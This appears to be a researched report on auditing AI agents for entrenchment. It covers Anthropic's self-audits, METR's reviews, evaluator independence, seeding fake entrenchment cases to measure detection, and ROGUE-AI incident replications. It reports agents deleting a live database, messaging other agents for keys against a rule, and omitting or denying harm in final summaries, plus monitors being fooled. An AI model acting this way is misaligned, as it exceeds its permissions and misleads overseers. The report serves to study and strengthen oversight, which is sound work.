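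Anthropic has twice used its own models for something closer to a real audit. After finding the fourth break-in, it widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a method that catches only half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16.

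The company also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section of its August risk report, with access to confidential documents, source code and many internal discussions. Clubic reports that the model took 24 minutes and judged the section honest, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. The Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) adds that the model objected to the omission of the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model will therefore sometimes criticise its developer's risk reporting, but outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld a more serious criticism.

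Anthropic warned in its October filing for a share listing that AI systems assigned to assess other models have themselves misbehaved, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

The distributor could reduce the problem by using another developer's model for the second review and giving that model the preserved copies instead of the agent's summaries. People should also recheck a random sample of the items the model dismissed, because rechecking only its alarms would reveal false alarms but not what it missed.

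### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best-documented outside audits in this field are METR's reviews of AI developers. They examine a company's argument that its models are safe, which is harder to audit than a list of access keys but raises the same questions about the auditor's access and independence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any of the text, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

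The reviewers accepted the low rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and thought the monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

A reassuring report is weak evidence if the methods behind it would often miss a high risk. Suppose that before reading any report, an auditor puts the chance of a high risk at 20 per cent. A company with good methods would report a low risk 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and only 10 per cent of the time when it is high. A reassuring report from that company cuts the auditor's estimate to under 3 per cent. If the company's methods would instead produce a reassuring report 70 per cent of the time when the risk is high, the estimate falls only to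 about 16 per cent, however long the report is. Likewise, if a utility's monitoring has never found an unapproved key, the auditors should ask when it last found anything, to judge whether it would detect such a key.

A review based on one document can test whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the logs behind it are complete. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so the contrast doesn't prove that better access produced the disagreement.

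Giving auditors more access can also leave outsiders less able to check their work. The November work included staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted a lot of it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to verify.

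### How independent an auditor can be

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need its approval to publish.

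Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements, and rules out evaluators who own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Critics doubt that the current evaluators meet that standard. Accenture, the first company Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation.

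Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. The last objection seems the strongest. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that its staff can criticize people they know, but their integrity would not help if Anthropic ended their access.

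A utility can avoid some of these problems more easily, because many firms know how to audit computer systems and few of their auditors have friends at the supplier. The utility should still have the auditors report to its board or a regulator, and agree with them in advance that the manager responsible for the agent can correct factual errors in the report but not remove findings. The agent's supplier shouldn't choose the auditor or hold the only copy of the evidence.

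Ajeya Cotra of METR worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. That is a good reason to distrust a certificate stating that an agent has no tendency to entrench itself. It matters much less for the distributor's auditors, who can determine whether a key works, who asked for it and whether the planners can open their files.

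## Planting entrenchment to measure whether audits find it

An audit that finds nothing could mean that the system is clean or that the auditors missed what was there. A company can measure how much its auditors miss by planting harmless imitations of entrenchment and counting how many the audit finds. Software testers have planted errors in programs for the same purpose since about 1970.

### Building the exercise

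The electricity distributor could include the exercise in its yearly audit. Its auditors already work from preserved copies of the company's logs, settings and disks. A small control team can use those copies to build a replica of the system, plant the cases there, and give the auditors the replica as if it were the usual copy. The replica has no connection to live equipment, so a planted case can't interrupt a service. It also contains whatever the agent really did, so the same audit can find genuine cases. The team keeps an untouched copy as evidence.

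Suppose the team plants 20 cases, five for each sign.

| Sign | Example of a planted case | Why it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained credential | A working key whose listed owner has never heard of it | It opens only an empty table |
| Redundant copy | A stored image of the agent, with a timer that starts it | The image writes one line to a log and never calls a model |
| Undocumented dependency | A monthly report that needs a file only the agent produces | Nobody uses the report |
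| Obsolete fallback | A manual procedure that needs a file the planners can't open | The real procedure stays as it was |

The planted cases should range from obvious to subtle. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, advises testers to spread planted errors across all of a program's functions and every level of severity. If all five planted keys had no listed owner, a simple search would find them, and the distributor would learn nothing about its chances of finding a key with a false owner listed.

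The team also adds 20 innocent oddities, such as a forgotten test account, and makes sure the records explain them. Without the oddities, auditors could get a perfect score by reporting everything strange. The most useful oddities differ from a planted case in only one respect. For example, the replica might contain two spare images of the agent, one with an approved request for a recovery test and one without. Before the audit, someone who has seen the list checks that the auditors' records are enough to find every planted case and explain every oddity.

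The auditors don't know about the exercise. The control team keeps its list of planted items on paper, where neither the auditors nor the agent can read it, and the auditors work their usual hours with their usual tools. If they ask an engineer about a planted key, the engineer can honestly say they don't recognise it. If the auditors want to suspend the agent over a finding, the control team first checks the list and stops them only if the finding was planted.

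Afterwards, the team removes each planted case and ticks it off, and a second person confirms that nothing remains. McConnell warns that teams often forget to remove planted errors. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the agency's testers got into a critical infrastructure organisation through a hidden access point that an earlier security test had probably left behind.

### Scoring the audit

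Suppose that two auditors spend ten working days on the replica, or 160 hours between them, with these results:

| Sign | Planted cases found | 95% interval | Median time to discovery | Innocent oddities reported as entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained credentials | 5 of 5 | 57–100% | 2 days | 1 of 5 |
| Redundant copies | 5 of 5 | 57–100% | 3 days | 0 of 5 |
| Undocumented dependencies | 3 of 5 | 23–88% | 9 days | 1 of 5 |
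| Obsolete fallbacks | 4 of 5 | 38–96% | 7 days | 0 of 5 |
| All | 17 of 20 | 64–95% | 4.5 days | 2 of 20 |

The auditors found 85 per cent of the planted cases, but 20 cases are too few to establish their true detection rate precisely. The intervals in the table use a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the share found, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. A simpler textbook formula would put the upper limit above 100 per cent when auditors find 17 of 20. If the distributor planted 20 cases a year for five years and the auditors found 85 of the 100, the interval would narrow to between 77 and 91 per cent, provided the audit hadn't changed.

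The intervals for single signs are so wide that these results can't show whether the auditors are really worse at finding dependencies than at finding keys. They are probably still too narrow, because they assume that the cases are independent, but auditors who never open a storage system miss every case in it.

When calculating the median time to discovery, the team should count a missed case as taking longer than the whole audit. Leaving out the two missed dependencies would cut the median for that sign from nine days to eight, making the auditors look faster because they had missed the hardest cases. *StepShield* (2026), an evaluation framework for software that monitors agents, also measures when a monitor raises the alarm and distinguishes prompt detection from alarms that go off before the agent has done anything wrong.

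The auditors wrongly accused the agent over 2 of the 20 innocent oddities, or 10 per cent, with an interval from 3 to 30 per cent. Leaving aside any genuine cases, 17 of their 19 accusations were correct. That looks excellent, but half of the oddities in the exercise were planted. If only 1 oddity in 100 in the live system were entrenchment, the chance that an accusation by the same auditors was correct would be:

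(0.01 × 0.85) ÷ (0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 8%

The team should also record why the auditors missed a case, because the remedy depends on the reason. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, gave eleven language models the logs of reconstructed attacks and varied which logs were available. On average, the models gathered enough evidence for 44.3 per cent of the attackers' actions that the logs could reveal, but cited enough in their reports for only 25.0 per cent. Keeping more logs would help when an action left no record, but not when an investigator retrieved the evidence and then left it out of the report.

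### Estimating how many genuine cases remain

Suppose the audit also finds five genuine cases. Error seeding uses the planted cases to estimate how many genuine ones there are in total:

estimated total = genuine cases found × planted cases ÷ planted cases found = 5 × 20 ÷ 17 ≈ 5.9

So roughly one genuine case remains undetected. The estimated total would be 5.3 if the true detection rate were 95 per cent, and 7.8 if it were 64 per cent. Even if the rate were exactly 85 per cent, the number of undetected cases would still be uncertain because of chance. If every possible total had been equally likely beforehand, there would be a 38 per cent chance that none remained and an 11 per cent chance that three or more did.

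When an audit finds no genuine cases, the formula gives an estimate of zero, even if the auditors found only one of the 20 planted cases. The detection rate is then more informative, because auditors who find 85 per cent of cases would miss a single genuine one 15 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that genuine cases are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder. The control team plants its cases within a few days and can plant only what it thinks of, whereas an agent's changes may build up over months among thousands of ordinary ones. If the auditors find genuine cases only half as often as planted ones, the five they found imply a total of about 12, with seven hidden. Genuine cases could also be easier to find, because an agent that isn't trying to hide anything may leave more obvious traces than a careful control team would.

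Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) simulated this problem for software with 400 real faults and 100 planted ones. Testers found real faults at half the rate of planted ones, but the estimate assumed equal rates. The average estimate was 238 real faults after testers had found half of the planted ones, and 304 after they had found 90 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals included the true number in only 2 per cent of the simulations at the earlier point and in none at the later one, because further testing narrowed the intervals faster than it brought the estimate closer to 400.

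Yip and colleagues recommend finding out from another source how much harder real faults are to find than planted ones, or making the planted ones as realistic as possible. A company can also compare the findings of two audit teams that work separately, a method McConnell describes for software testers. If one team finds five genuine cases, the other finds four, and three of these are the same, the estimated total is 5 × 4 ÷ 3, or about 6.7. This method needs no planted cases, but the estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same difficult cases.

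### Rebuilding real incidents with ROGUE-AI

Designers can make planted cases more realistic by basing them on what agents have actually done. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that turns public reports of agent incidents into controlled tests. Its AI agents collected 253 reported incidents and checked them against the most detailed sources available, which led to corrections in 76 records. The agents then built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents.

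Almost every replication has a matched control, meant to be the same environment without the reported cause. One replication recreates a 2025 incident in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database. Its software tests use the live database, while the control's tests use a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the replication sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

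Across all 108 replications, agents running five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions that included the blamed cause and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. In 51 of the replications, no model caused the harm at first. The researchers reran these with older or weaker models, or corrected the replication, and eventually reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of the 108. Because it includes these reruns, the 89 per cent figure does not measure how often current models repeat the mistakes.

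One replication covers the start of the July intrusion at Hugging Face. It gave 70 agents separate tasks, but half of them lacked a key they needed. When a line in their settings listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it, the first within about a minute. When the same line listed a read-only server, no agent posted. In a separate run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. The replication could not include the break-in, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

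ROGUE-AI tests agents, not auditors, and the most common harm in its real-world incidents was data loss rather than entrenchment. But a company could use ROGUE-AI sessions to test auditors by giving them the logs and final state of a harmful session and of its control, then asking which one contains the harm. The company should leave out the agent's closing summary or treat it as a claim to check, because agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

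### Compulsory tests in European finance

Large European financial firms already have to run a related blind exercise called threat-led penetration testing, in which hired or in-house testers imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant banks to do this at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, although the ECB (2025) notes that it can change the interval.

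The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. Besides the most important banks, they cover institutions such as securities depositories and payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, unless the authorities decide a test isn't justified. A small control team manages the test without telling the firm's defenders. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The defenders then have ten weeks to write their own report and replay what happened with the testers. Testers must remove any backdoors and plan for someone later restoring a backup that contains their tools.

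Each test uses at least three scenarios, one of which may be based on a fictional future threat. A bank could use the fictional scenario to test whether its staff would notice an agent that kept its access after removal. But testers may not deliberately compromise the continuity of a critical function, so they couldn't break a fallback that the bank might need or make a live payment service depend on an agent. The bank would have to plant those cases in a replica of its systems.

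The regulation follows the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which national authorities can also extend to utilities. Tests under the framework don't end in a pass or a fail. That probably makes firms more willing to learn from them, but it also means they don't produce the detection rate an auditor needs. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), from a similar programme in Britain, draws on 13 tests and counts 469 successful tactics by the testers. It reports weak detection at some firms but doesn't give the number of tactics the defenders noticed.

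### Exercises that planted lasting access

CISA's test of the critical infrastructure organisation is closer to what the distributor needs, although it involved no AI agents. Over about three months, CISA's testers gave themselves lasting access to several servers and then staged 13 events to see how the defenders would respond. When they created administrator accounts on a workstation and a server, an automatic rule removed the accounts' administrator rights, but nobody noticed the new accounts. The testers also created accounts with control over the organisation's whole Windows network. The alert for this was switched off, but it worked after staff turned it on and the testers repeated the step.

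The exercise also showed that removal can disrupt operations. Defenders noticed unusual use of a key on one server that managed many others. In a real attack, they would have had to shut that server down, which would have interrupted hundreds of systems.

CISA (2024) describes a longer exercise that began without notice at a federal agency in 2023. The defenders did not detect the testers during the first phase, which lasted about five months. The testers left the system logs intact so that the agency could investigate afterwards. The agency needed logs from four kinds of source to understand how far the testers had gone.

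Other researchers have planted cases and measured detection rates, but for a narrower range of signs. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tested a backdoor-detection tool on 63 altered software changes and releases. The tool found the backdoor in 90 per cent of runs on individual changes and 83 per cent of runs on releases. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) asks language models to find an insider threat in 51 days of records from a fictional organisation, looking at seven days at a time. Entrenchment that builds over months would be hard to see in such a short window. *PRWeaver* planted attacks split across several code changes, and *SecRespond* planted persistence on ten cloud machines.

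METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who took the place of an AI model inside Anthropic. The researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed this almost immediately.

Testers have planted credentials and other lasting access many times, but none of these exercises planted an undocumented dependency or an obsolete fallback for auditors to find. The distributor would therefore have no published detection rates to compare with its own for those two of the four signs.

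### Whether the results would hold for a real agent

Human designers may not imitate an AI agent well. They tend to think of what a human intruder would do, such as hiding a key, and might never think of deleting an unused link because it looks untidy. The distributor can reduce this problem by copying real cases from earlier audits, or by letting an agent work in the replica for a few weeks and keeping whatever it leaves behind.

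A study that plants entrenchment should also use several designers. To check ROGUE-AI's replications, a second model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first replications. Agents caused harm about equally often in both sets, in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the old. But for only 6 of the 11 incidents did both versions give the same result on whether the harm recurred. The result for any single planted case may therefore depend heavily on who built it, and an average over many designers' cases is more trustworthy.

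If the planted cases are cruder than the changes an agent would make, a high detection rate is less reliable than a low one. Auditors who find 17 of 20 crude cases might still miss an agent's subtler changes, but if they find only 5, they almost certainly need a better method.

Auditors who know about an exercise will probably do better than usual. The European Commission's reason for keeping tests secret is that staff who expect one are likely to be more alert. CISA's test of the critical infrastructure organisation fits this. The defenders detected much of the activity on their Linux machines after CISA had officially warned them about the entry route, but little on their Windows machines. The Windows machines also had weaker monitoring, so the warning may not explain the whole difference.

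Planting cases in the auditors' usual copies avoids most of this problem, at least the first time. Once auditors learn that some findings are planted, they may treat a genuine one as part of an exercise. The control team should therefore run some audits with no planted cases, and auditors should report every finding in the normal way. An announced exercise still has some value, because if auditors miss a case when they expect a test, they would probably miss it on an ordinary day too.

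AI models may also learn from published cases. A model used as an auditor could score too well by recognising a planted case from its training data, and an agent could learn which signs auditors look for. To test for recognition in ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each of the 108 replications, and the models named the right incident for only 12. Comparison with the controls supported the reported cause, at least weakly, in 7 of those 12 replications and in 48 of the other 96, so recognising an incident made no clear difference.

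That is reassuring, but 12 cases is a small sample, and a model could be influenced by an incident it can't name. The distributor can test its own AI auditor by mixing published cases with new ones of similar difficulty. If the auditor finds 9 of 10 published cases and 5 of 10 new ones, it may be relying on memory, although a gap that large could also be chance. The distributor should use only new cases for the yearly score, and it can publish its method and results without publishing the cases.
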